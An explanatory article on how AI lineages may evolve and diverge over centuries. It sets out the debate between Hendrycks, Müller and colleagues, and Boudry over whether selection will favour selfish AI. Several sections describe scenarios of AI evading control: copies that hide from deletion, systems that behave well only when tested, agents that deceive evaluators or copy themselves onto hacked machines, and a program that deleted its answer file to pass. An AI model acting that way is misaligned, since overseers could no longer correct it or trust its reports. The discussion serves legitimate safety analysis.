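# Long-run diversity among AI systems and the coordination problems it could create

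## What it means for AI systems to last, evolve and diverge

Long-run diversity among AI systems is a topic in AI safety and governance. People, and perhaps AI systems too, may go on copying AI systems, adapting them to new purposes and replacing them with successors for centuries. The topic covers how different the descendants could become from one another, and whether very different systems could still work together and stay under human supervision. The literature draws heavily on evolutionary biology and, to a lesser extent, on economics and political theory. Modern AI systems are only a few years old, so any claim about what they will be like in three hundred years is an extrapolation.

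Most current AI systems are built around a model, which is a large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces useful outputs. Anyone who has this file can copy the model exactly or train it further on narrower material, a process called fine-tuning. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download and modify, and these models are usually called open-weight.

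### What could last for centuries

A single model is a poor candidate for an AI system that lasts, because it may be in service for little more than a year. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page shows that Claude Sonnet 4.5, dated 29 September 2025, went out of service fourteen months later, on 30 November 2026, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the recommended replacement. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, on 11 December 2026, after sixteen months.

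AI systems can last as a lineage, a series in which each system is a copy of an earlier one, learned from it, or was designed by it. A generation is one step in a lineage, from a system to its direct successor. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps lineages among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. One of its family trees starts from Granite 3.1, an IBM language model, and has 147 members over five generations. Some members are fine-tuned versions of their parent, and others are quantizations, which are compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware.

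Evolution depends more on the number of generations than on the number of years. Hendrycks (2023) makes this point in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* and imagines AI systems that design their own successors, producing several generations in a few minutes. No commercial lineage is close to that speed today. But even at one generation a year, AI systems would go through 300 generations in three centuries, which would take humans roughly 7,500 years.

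An archive of exact copies could also last, but it does not evolve. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every model the company has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Few companies last for centuries, so the promise is modest on this timescale. Open weights stored on thousands of private disks may well last longer.

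Finally, an institution that runs on AI could outlast every model it uses. A tax office might replace its model once a year for two hundred years but keep the same records, the same rules and perhaps the same test for choosing each new model. If the test did stay the same, it would shape the lineage of models more than any single model would.

### One base model, three descendants

Qwen2.5 is a family of open-weight language models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in several sizes in 2024. Its base models can hold a conversation and answer general questions, and other developers build their own models from them.

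One descendant of Qwen2.5 is HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical assistant introduced in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (2024). *AdaThink-Med* (2025) describes how it was trained. The developers took the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 and trained it on 20,000 long worked answers to medical exam questions. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever scores well. This stage used another 20,000 exam questions, and a second language model judged the answers. The *AdaThink-Med* researchers trained the resulting model further, producing another generation.

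In *AlphaQuanter*, Deng, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-weight model, and a smaller one, to trade stocks. The system can look up share prices, company accounts, news sentiment and economic statistics before choosing BUY, SELL or HOLD each day. The reward depended on how the price moved over the following days. After a strong rise, for example, BUY earned 1 point, HOLD lost 0.75 and SELL lost 1.

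The third descendant controls heating and cooling. In *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with only 1.5 billion weights, first on 5,000 worked examples from a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, and then by scoring its responses to temperature readings. A command that matched an expert's rules earned 1 point, and a command to heat when it should have cooled lost 0.75. With a checking program that could send wrong answers back for another try, the trained model's commands matched the rules 91.5% of the time, compared with 39.5% for the original model with the same program. All of this took place in a simulation of one heated space, which is far from factory conditions. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports work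 closer to those conditions, in which researchers fine-tuned several general models on pairs of events and commands for automation equipment, and the larger ones reached 95–100% accuracy.

Whether these three are related depends on how lineage is defined. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it inherited another model's weights, not if it merely shares architecture or code. By that definition, the doctor and the trader share a parent, and the controller descends from a smaller model in the same family. A broader definition also counts learning from another system's outputs, which makes DeepSeek-R1 a second parent of the controller. Over centuries the broader definition is probably more useful, because traits can also pass through outputs.

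Most of the differences so far come from training data and fine-tuning, and some come from the trader's tools. Memory is another source of differences. The trading agents in *QuantAgents* (2025) keep records of market information, past strategies and research reports, and retrieve the ten most similar cases before each decision. Two such agents with identical weights would therefore act differently after some time in different markets.

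Users can also affect which models and traits last. OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then brought it back for paying subscribers after people who had grown attached to its agreeable manner protested. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that the company removed it again in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. OpenAI says the model's successors incorporate feedback from GPT-4o's users, so some of what they liked may remain in the newer models.

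The last source of difference is the choice of successor. When OpenAI shuts down a base model, it also shuts down every fine-tuned version on its servers. A customer who has spent a year perfecting a specialised version must rebuild it on a successor model and loses whatever they cannot reproduce. Owners of models derived from open-weight ones do not face this deadline.

### Three conditions for natural selection

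The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection in a population: its members vary, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and some variants reproduce more than others. None of these conditions requires DNA or life, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three.

The Qwen2.5 example clearly shows that AI systems vary. Much of this variation is deliberate, unlike mutation in animals and plants. Bacteria can pick up a gene for antibiotic resistance from a quite different lineage, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this to the way an AI system could find useful code on the internet and build it in.

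For heredity, Hendrycks requires only some similarity between one version and the next, which can come from exact copying or imitation. Even a model trained from scratch usually reuses older data and designs. Laufer and colleagues found a family resemblance among models on Hugging Face, but they compared the descriptions attached to the models (licence, language, task and so on) rather than the models' behaviour.

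The Granite tree shows that some models reproduce more than others. IBM's model had eighteen direct descendants, and only two of them had descendants of their own.

These are low bars, and clearing them says little about how fast a population will change or in what direction. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the formal basis of the three conditions, is more informative:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w·Δz) / w̄

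Here z is a trait, w is the number of successors a system gets, and a bar marks an average. The left side is the change in the population's average trait over one generation. The first term on the right is selection, the process by which some variants get more copies or successors than others. The second term is change between a system and its own successors.

Suppose that half of a population of AI agents ask permission before they spend money and half do not. Each agent that asks gets one successor, and each agent that does not gets three. In the next generation the share that asks falls to 25%, although no agent has changed its behaviour. If retraining also causes a tenth of the askers' successors to stop asking, the share falls by another 2.5 percentage points. A single lineage with one successor at each step has no variants to select among, so it changes only when a successor behaves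 differently from its predecessor. Gradual change of this kind in a lineage's goals is called value drift, whether or not anyone intended it.

The equation does not specify who or what decides how many successors a system gets. The philosopher Maarten Boudry considers this the central question in his Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). In his view, evolving by some form of selection does not in itself make AI systems selfish or dangerous, because the outcome depends entirely on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

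Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, had raised the same issue in 1863 in "Darwin Among the Machines," a letter to a Christchurch newspaper signed "Cellarius." "We are ourselves creating our own successors," he wrote in the letter, which is included in his *Canterbury Pieces*. He suggested that usefulness to people had shaped machines as natural selection shaped animals and plants, and gave the example of the pocket watch, a small descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He expected people to control the breeding of machines at least until machines developed reproductive organs of their own, and he noticed that machinery already helped to make machinery. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine on earth, and it is hard to say how seriously he meant any of it.

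### Abilities, values and means of communication

Divergence is growing difference between lineages in abilities, values or behaviour. Abilities are the easiest of these to measure. They often follow the niche, a task or environment in which one kind of system does better than its rivals. Wang and colleagues compared their small controller with DeepSeek-V3, a model hundreds of times its size. DeepSeek-V3 was slightly more accurate, at 98.5% against 96.7%, but it took 6.28 seconds per decision, against 3.84 for the small controller. The small controller can also run on local equipment without sending plant data elsewhere, so a factory may choose it despite its slightly lower accuracy.

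Values are what a system aims at, and they can differ between systems of equal ability. The trader's training rewarded correct bets on prices, and the doctor's rewarded correct exam answers. Neither system necessarily holds profit or accuracy as a goal, since training can also instil habits that happened to score well.

How a system communicates can change while its abilities stay much the same. The controller gives orders in codes such as +Q, for one unit of heating. In one test, Wang and colleagues changed the unit's name from Q to F. The system's output then matched the expected symbols less often, but the temperature still stayed within range 95% of the time. A human engineer could quickly work out such a change. Lineages that had developed separate codes over hundreds of generations might need a translator, which its users would have to trust.

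Differences of all three kinds can lead to coordination problems, in which parties would all gain by acting together but may fail to do so. For example, when a few people in the front rows of a football match stand up to see better, those behind them must stand too. Soon the whole crowd is standing, less comfortable and with the same view as before. Everyone would prefer to sit, but nobody gains by sitting down alone.

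*AI Agents and Agentic AI in plant breeding* describes a hypothetical case involving two AI agents. One chooses which plants to cross for higher yield, and the other for disease resistance. Each does its job well, but together they settle on crosses that narrow the crop's genetic diversity, which later gains in both yield and resistance depend on. Both agents have reasonable goals and would achieve them better with a joint plan, but neither is assigned to make one.

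### Four views and the evidence for them

Views on the long-run outcome fall roughly into four groups. Hendrycks and, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that competition could produce many kinds of AI beyond human control, especially if "breeder" scenarios, where people decide which systems reproduce, give way to "ecosystem" scenarios, where the environment decides. Boudry expects people to keep choosing how AI systems evolve, much as they have with dogs and wheat, though *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) notes that he grants that uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat. A third view is that variety will not last because AI systems will become alike or unite, possibly under a singleton (a single decision-making order that no rival can challenge) and with lock-in of some values, which would stay fixed for a very long time. The fourth view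 is that many different AI systems can coexist and keep one another in check.

None of the evidence covers centuries. Experiments on present models, such as the Qwen2.5 studies, are the most solid, but they follow only one or two generations over a few months. Mathematical models like the Price equation can cover any number of generations, but their conclusions are only as good as their inputs. For decades, researchers have also simulated evolution with small programs that copy themselves and mutate, and Müller and colleagues draw on those experiments. These programs go through many generations but are far simpler than language models. For much longer periods, there are only analogies from the evolution of species and from the history of languages, states and religions. How much can be inferred from these analogies is disputed, because no species could ever store an exact copy of itself or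 redesign its own offspring.

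## The view that competition will produce many kinds of AI beyond human control

People currently decide how many successors an AI system gets. Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, expects people to lose that power because of competition between companies and between armies. Müller and colleagues, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, give a similar warning based on biology. Their paper "Evolvable AI", published in PNAS in April 2026, argues that AI systems may soon evolve much as organisms do, and that people could lose control of the process.

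### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Hendrycks's two main claims are that natural selection may come to shape AI systems more than their developers' intentions do, and that it tends to favour selfish behaviour. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others. Behaviour can be selfish in this sense without any selfish intention, as when a cuckoo leaves its eggs for other birds to raise.

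The argument starts with companies giving their AI agents different goals, such as designing a car or planning an advertising campaign, and different limits on how to pursue them. At first people check the agents' work carefully. After months or years without a serious mistake, they check less, because checking costs money. They then hand over larger and vaguer tasks, along with access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse lose business to those that hand over more control.

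Competition also weakens the limits that companies set on their agents. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when doing so is profitable and it is unlikely to be caught. Hendrycks expects agents like the second to do better and spread.

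Even a small advantage would eventually make rule-breakers the majority. If 1% of agents had the weaker limit and each produced 10% more successors than a law-abiding agent, they would make up half of the population after about 48 generations and 99% after about 96. But if inspectors found and removed one in eleven rule-breakers in each generation, the advantage would disappear. The argument therefore depends on how large an advantage rule-breaking gives and how often inspectors catch it, and Hendrycks measures neither.

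Other undesirable traits could spread in the same way. An agent that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful, especially if its buyers cannot judge its work. An agent deeply embedded in a company's daily operations is hard to switch off, so it may outlast an equally capable rival. Agents that gain money and influence can achieve more for their owners, who then have a reason to use more of them.

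Armies face even stronger pressure. Hendrycks imagines wartime leaders who believe they have a 10% chance of losing control of their AI weapons if they give the weapons more autonomy, but will certainly be defeated if they don't. The leaders might well accept the risk, and so might their enemies, although neither side wants AI systems to take over.

In the final step, AI systems run the development of new AI systems. People would then have little say over the next generation, and the systems least constrained by their original design would change the fastest.

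Hendrycks's main historical evidence is how AI has changed since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. Engineers could read Deep Blue's rules and explain its moves. Modern systems learn for themselves and can do far more, but even their developers do not fully understand them. This shows that developers have given up transparency for performance. But the newer systems won by being better at their tasks, so their success does not show that selfish systems beat unselfish ones.

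Evolution also produces cooperation, and Hendrycks considers whether that would protect people. Animals often help others that can return the favour, but people may have little to offer a far more capable AI system. Animals also help their relatives, and a gene for such help can spread when r × b > c, where r is how closely the two animals are related, b is how much the recipient gains and c is how much the helper loses. People and AI systems are not relatives, so r is close to zero. Finally, cooperative groups can outcompete uncooperative ones, but a group of AI systems might do better without human members. AI systems could therefore cooperate with one another but not with people, although Hendrycks hopes that a coalition of people and AI systems could restrain selfish AI systems.

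### From breeding to an ecosystem

Müller and colleagues distinguish breeding by people from selection by an open environment, and computer scientists have worked with both for decades. In an evolutionary algorithm, a central program scores the candidates and copies the best. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) classes this as artificial selection. Programs that copy themselves undergo natural selection instead. The earliest example was Darwin, a program created at Bell Labs in 1961.

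AI evolution today is mostly breeding. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists several examples of this from the PNAS paper. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt repeatedly vary the instructions given to language models and keep the versions that work best. AutoML-Zero started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered some central ideas of machine learning.

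Müller and colleagues consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe, but they do not think it is safe. Farmers breed cattle for milk or a calm temperament, and neither trait helps a cow escape. AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive them, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. In Quillette, Boudry draws a more hopeful lesson from domestication.

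Testing is another weakness of breeding. Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, argue that people can judge very complex AI systems only by their behaviour, and that such tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Selection can also reward a system for exploiting the test. *The artificial life lesson* describes how this happened with GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software. In one experiment, GenProg changed a faulty sorting program so that it returned an empty list, which passed the test because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another, the test compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. GenProg produced a program that deleted the file, and from then on every program got a perfect score.

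The reply also describes a route from breeding to an ecosystem. An AI system that can deceive people and act on its own gains influence over them, which may help it acquire further abilities, possibly including the ability to make copies of itself that vary and pass on their differences. It would then no longer need a breeder. Parts of this route already exist. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they broke into computers and made unauthorised copies there. They acknowledge that these abilities did not come from evolution. The rest of the route is extrapolation, and their case for acting now rests partly on the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty does not justify delay when the possible harm is irreversible.

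Copying alone does not meet Lewontin's conditions. Without selection that carries over into later generations, according to *Evolutionary Systems Thinking* (2026), an AI system is only searching for solutions to a problem that someone else has set. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest checking an AI system and its surroundings for five things:

- it can copy itself or start new instances without help
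- its memories, tools or code carry over to later versions
- something changes them, such as retraining or self-modification
- some versions do better than others, for example in the market or at avoiding detection
- it has access to the outside world through browsers, cloud computers or robots

Some of these already occur together. In a research project called Continual Harness, an agent rewrites its own instructions, skills and memory while it works. However, The Brighter Side of News reported that in April 2026 such self-improving systems still ran mostly in sandboxes, which are closed test environments under human supervision.

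### Why AI could evolve faster than organisms

AI systems routinely inherit what earlier versions learned. An agent can write what it has learned into a file that every copy of it can start with, and each round of fine-tuning starts from weights that earlier training produced. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals evolved this way. Such inheritance plays at most a small part in animal evolution. A mouse that learns to avoid a trap, for example, cannot pass the lesson on in its genes.

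AI developers can also combine traits from separate lineages by merging the weights of two models or attaching an adapter, a small set of extra weights that gives a model a particular skill. Müller and colleagues compare this with cancer as well as with gene exchange in bacteria. A tumour can switch on growth programs that the body already has instead of evolving every ability from scratch. People have been making merges and adapters for years, but an AI system that searched public code for modules to help itself spread would be new.

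The third advantage is foresight. Most random mutations are useless or harmful, so evolution needs large populations and many generations to find a good one. A language model can read a program, work out what is wrong with it and write a better version. The Brighter Side of News mentions two systems that already work roughly like this, AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. They write new code, test it and build on the changes that succeed. But people choose the tasks these systems improve at. Müller and colleagues suggest that a future system could work out which abilities would help it survive and copy itself, and then acquire them.

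An AI system could be dangerous without human-level intelligence. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that people and AI systems depend on some of the same resources, so AI systems that copied themselves efficiently would eventually take some that people need.

### How imperfect control selects for escape

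Müller and colleagues expect any imperfect control on the reproduction of AI systems to select most strongly for whatever helps a system get around it. In the same way, the bacteria that survive an antibiotic are mostly resistant, and they produce the next generation.

Suppose that one in a thousand unauthorised copies of an AI system has a feature that hides it completely, and that people delete 99% of the other copies. After one round of deletion, hidden copies make up 9% of the survivors. If the survivors multiply and people repeat the search, that share rises to 91%. If each search deleted only half of the ordinary copies, the hidden share would be 0.4% after two rounds. The more thorough search therefore selects much more strongly for hiding.

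However, a thorough search also leaves fewer survivors. If only a hundred copies existed to begin with, probably none would be hidden, and the search would leave about one ordinary copy to find. Strict control could therefore work if it came early, which fits the authors' demand for complete human control over AI reproduction.

Hendrycks adds that an intelligent system need not hide its bad behaviour all the time. He cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because aggressive people behave well when they expect punishment. Similarly, Volkswagen sold cars with software that reduced emissions only during official tests. An AI system that could recognise a test might behave well until the test was over, and removing the systems that failed would leave a larger share of systems like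 this.

The evolution of resistance in bacteria and pests is well documented. Applying it to AI is an analogy, since no one has yet watched a population of AI systems evolve over many generations to escape human control. But some evidence comes from much simpler programs, which have evolved defences against one another and then ways around them.

### Parasites in Tierra

The best-known example is Tierra, a simulation by Tom Ray, a biologist then at the University of Delaware. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a virtual computer with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with a single program of 80 instructions that only measured its own length and copied itself into free memory. Its descendants competed for memory and processor time. Once the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, generally the oldest and those that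 made the most errors. Random mutations changed about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Ray told the University of Delaware Messenger that, apart from the architecture of the virtual computer, "nothing else was predefined."

About 375 programs soon filled the available memory, and parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps. One parasite arose from a single changed bit. The original program used one marker for the start of its copying routine and another for its own end. The mutation turned the first marker into the second, so the program calculated its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and copied only those 45. Its offspring had no copying routine, but Tierra let programs run one another's code, so the offspring reproduced by using a neighbour's routine. Where conditions favoured small programs, parasites multiplied until hosts became scarce, then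 died back while the hosts recovered, much like predators and prey.

Hosts of 79 instructions then evolved that resisted the parasites. Later, a parasite of 51 instructions got past their resistance, which none of the 14 other parasites of that length that Ray tested could do. In some runs he found hyper-parasites, which exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and made the parasite copy the hyper-parasite from then on. This drove the parasites extinct. The hyper-parasites gave rise to cooperative programs that could reproduce only next to one another. Cheats of 27 instructions then slipped in between them and took over their processor time.

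Ray designed none of these strategies, but he made them possible by letting programs run each other's code and by creating a programming language in which a random change would often leave a working program. In ordinary machine code, almost any random change breaks the program, so Tierra is a poor guide to how easily ordinary software would evolve by mutation. Language models may get around this problem because they can change code deliberately. Ray also took the danger of escape seriously. He used a virtual computer partly because programs that evolved on real machines might spread like viruses and be hard to eradicate.

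A later simulation, Avida, kept each program in its own protected memory and rewarded it for solving logic problems. According to The Brighter Side of News, conflict appeared there too, and in experiments with hosts and parasites it repeatedly drove the evolution of more complex functions. Cheating and parasitism are thus established results in digital evolution, but it is still only a prediction that AI agents would evolve them in the real economy.

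### New kinds create niches for further kinds

Tierra also provides some evidence about diversity. Ray ran host programs of 20 different lengths together with mutation turned off. After 30 million steps, only eight lengths remained. When he repeated the experiment with a parasite added, 16 remained, including the parasite. He called this a keystone effect, an ecological term for when one species has an unusually large influence on how many others survive.

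New kinds of AI systems could also create niches for others. If many companies used AI agents to buy supplies, someone could profit from agents that posted fake offers. Buyers would then want agents that detected fakes, and forgers would want agents that learned what the detectors missed. The later agents would have no niche without the earlier ones. Multicellular animals similarly opened up new niches, such as burrowing and new kinds of hunting, while single-celled organisms kept many of their old niches and gained others, including the guts of animals. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* presents this as grounds for hope that people might keep a niche too. But new kinds can also destroy old niches, as cyanobacteria did when they began to release oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life.

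Hendrycks expects variety for more practical reasons too. Companies, armies and private users want different things, and a team of specialists often does better than a team of identical members. A varied population is also less likely to fail all at once when conditions change.

Müller and colleagues go further and suggest that AI could bring about a major evolutionary transition, a rare change in how life is organised, such as the step from single cells to bodies. They see early signs in teams of AI agents that work as one unit. Open Forum is more cautious, because similar trends occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems still depend on people for maintenance and that their evolution is not yet open-ended.

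Open environments do not always stay diverse. Tierra's hyper-parasites left behind a population of close relatives, and EPFL, a Swiss university, notes that Tierra, like other digital evolution systems, eventually stopped producing anything new. Variety seems to need turnover as well as competition. *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* reports experiments with a grid of cells that copy themselves. In one long run, cells kept dying and leaving empty space, and many lineages survived. In another, the grid filled up, few cells died, and the population settled into stable colonies of near-identical members.

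AI systems with different abilities may still have similar values. Hendrycks thinks the AI in a well-known thought experiment, which takes over the world to make paperclips, would fare badly against rivals without such a pointless obsession. He also describes a process called fitness convergence, in which AI systems that can edit their own values compete, and those that care about anything besides their own survival and spread lose out. AI doctors, traders and factory controllers could then do very different work and still share the same basic aim. This is one of the more speculative parts of his argument. Natural selection also produced humans, who care about much besides having children, although they have never been able to rewrite their own values directly.

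## The view that people will keep choosing how AI systems evolve

Hendrycks expects competition to produce selfish AI systems because natural selection has so often produced selfish animals. In *The Selfish Machine?*, a 2025 reply in Philosophical Studies, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich start with the example of dogs, which meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection even though many breeds are meek and obedient. People decided which dogs could breed, and they usually killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich think that companies, regulators and customers now do much the same with AI systems.

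### Evolution by degrees

Lewontin's conditions are a minimum, and they do not distinguish selection by a dog breeder from selection by a drought. Boudry and Friederich use a finer scheme, the "Darwinian spaces" that the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith introduced in 2009. Each dimension is a feature that an evolving population can have to a greater or lesser degree, such as how accurately offspring copy their parents or how much an individual's success depends on its own traits instead of luck. Wild animals are close to the textbook case of Darwinian evolution. Empires are a marginal case, because they grow at one another's expense but have no clear moment of reproduction.

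Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development does not closely fit the textbook case of natural selection. Developers borrow ideas from competitors, so a design can have several lines of descent, and they often replace a design outright instead of adjusting it. Above all, they can partly predict what a change will do, and they choose which versions to keep. That choice matters more than where the changes come from. Plant breeders, for example, sometimes use radiation to cause random mutations, but they still decide which plants to grow again.

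According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks uses the minimal definition of natural selection to show that AI systems are subject to it, then draws conclusions that follow only from blind selection, which no foresighted agent directs. Blind selection spreads traits that help their bearers leave descendants, as a drive to survive and gather resources nearly always does, whereas a breeder spreads the traits he or she prefers.

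On this view, something is domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. AI systems are domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making altered copies of itself. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous; for example, an army could breed AI weapons for lethality and control every step. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) accepts that people select AI systems for usefulness and submissiveness, but warns that a system bred to please may confirm its users' delusions.

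Competition might still force people who breed AI systems to accept dangerous traits. Boudry and Friederich answer that flying became much safer even though airlines competed hard, because passengers wanted safety, regulators demanded it, and failures were expensive. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, for example, exposed poor security and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They concede that AI has far more uses than an aircraft, so regulators cannot easily list everything that might go wrong, and that nobody fully understands how the systems work inside. But plant and animal breeders managed for millennia without knowing about DNA, although some of their potatoes were poisonous. The comparison with aviation is most reassuring when failures are as easy to see as a plane crash, and bad advice from an AI system may never come to light.

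### Many breeders, many breeds

Müller and colleagues object that no single breeder controls AI. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. They think this resembles ecology more than farming. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that domestication has usually worked this way. Thousands of people with different tastes produced dog breeds and medieval crops, often without a plan. He thinks variety among breeders makes it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one selfish type.

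If he is right, diversity and loss of control are separate matters. People could keep control of thousands of very different AI lineages, or lose control of a single uniform one.

An October 2026 experiment by Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, partly supports this view. Populations of 20 agents answered arithmetic questions for pay. All the agents used the same language model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. When an agent went bankrupt, a model replaced it by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. One market fined agents for wrong answers, while the other ignored mistakes and charged agents for each token (a word or piece of a word) they produced.

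After 25 rounds, average accuracy had risen from 37% to 94% in the first market and fallen from 37% to 10% in the second. Successful prompts in the first included instructions to work step by step, while one in the second began "You are a silent calculator." Two sets of human rules had thus produced two very different kinds of agent, without any agents evolving in the wild. Variety within a market could still shrink. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

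The experiment also exposes a weakness in the domestication argument. No rule rewarded wrong answers, and the agents did not know how the market worked. Accuracy collapsed because agents that wrote out less of their working made more mistakes. Breeders can get a trait that none of them wanted, especially if they pay for work without checking it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds, in a mathematical model of people and AI systems evolving together, that selection does not favour any alignment (behaviour that benefits people) when targeting falls below a minimum accuracy. Breeders have to be able to identify good systems as well as prefer them.

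Some people who select AI systems also have bad aims. Müller and colleagues point out that a platform may select for whatever keeps people watching or gets past a filter, and that adversaries select for the ability to attack. Boudry compares this to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive, which is harmful but still the result of human intentions. This affects the remedy, because a government can deter companies with fines or prosecution, which would not work on a drug-resistant bacterium.

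### A test case: the Darwin Gödel Machine

Both sides discuss the system that Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. It evolves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and repair software. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI system that would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Zhang and colleagues' system tests its changes instead of requiring a proof.

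A run begins with an archive containing one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files. Each round then has three steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. High scores raise an agent's chance of selection and existing offspring lower it, but the chance never reaches zero.
2. The parent examines its past test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. It does this with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stay the same throughout.
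3. The new agent attempts a small set of coding tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to try several solutions before choosing one. The archive helped because a poor agent could have excellent descendants. Scores dipped twice in the line leading to the best agent, and a version of the system that always built on the latest agent did worse.

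Müller and colleagues think that systems like this are becoming more like an ecosystem, partly because the agents get better at the skill they use to redesign themselves. Boudry sees this as ordinary breeding, since people chose the two tests and the scores largely determine which agents reproduce. The agents also cannot change the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive. A later system, *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), uses the same two tests.

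Boudry is right about the system as built, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions could modify the selection process, retrain the underlying language model and develop new tasks as the agents improve. Each change would give the system a decision that people now make. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in their agents, which ran in closed test environments, but they warn that repeated self-improvement could amplify bad traits that the tests do not measure.

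Even a system that made all these decisions might not evolve blindly. Boudry and Friederich expect advanced AI systems to plan their own evolution, and *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) lists such "agent-directed" evolution alongside the Darwinian and Lamarckian kinds. But this foresight protects people only if the system uses it on their behalf, and a system could design its successors carefully while disregarding what people want. Boudry and Friederich's case against blind selection is therefore stronger than the case that people will keep choosing how AI systems evolve.

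### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry shortened his essay into a commentary for PNAS, titled "Domesticated, not feral." He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thought Müller and colleagues had overstated how close it was. Their reply, in July 2026, focused on testing, deception and self-copying.

The first was their warning that tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no such failure. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times a day. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry acknowledges this risk but notes that dog breeders also selected for outward traits without understanding what produced them. However, misjudging a model can do harm on a much larger scale than misjudging one puppy, because the developer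 may have sold millions of copies.

Boudry responds to the argument that deception gives AI systems leverage over people by saying that deception in biology helps the deceiver survive or reproduce. A moth with misleading wing markings leaves more offspring, but in his view a deployed language model gains nothing by misleading a user. He thinks the model is imitating the deceptive people in its training data. This may explain where the behaviour comes from, but a false statement can mislead a tester whether or not the model benefits.

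Boudry and Friederich had already considered AI systems that hide selfish aims to pass selection. They objected that this account assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, deception would have to build up over many generations without developers selecting against it, and they knew of no compelling reason to expect that. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) describes conditions under which it could happen. In its model, AI systems design their descendants while people decide which ones get resources. If deceiving the evaluators gets a system more descendants than its real ability would, selection favours both ability and deception.

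The outcome then depends on whether the advantage from undetected deception outweighs the penalty for deception that is caught. Boudry believes selection already works against deception because AI companies retrain models that show it, and he cites improving scores on alignment tests. Those scores are weak evidence, since they would also improve if models got better at hiding bad behaviour during the tests.

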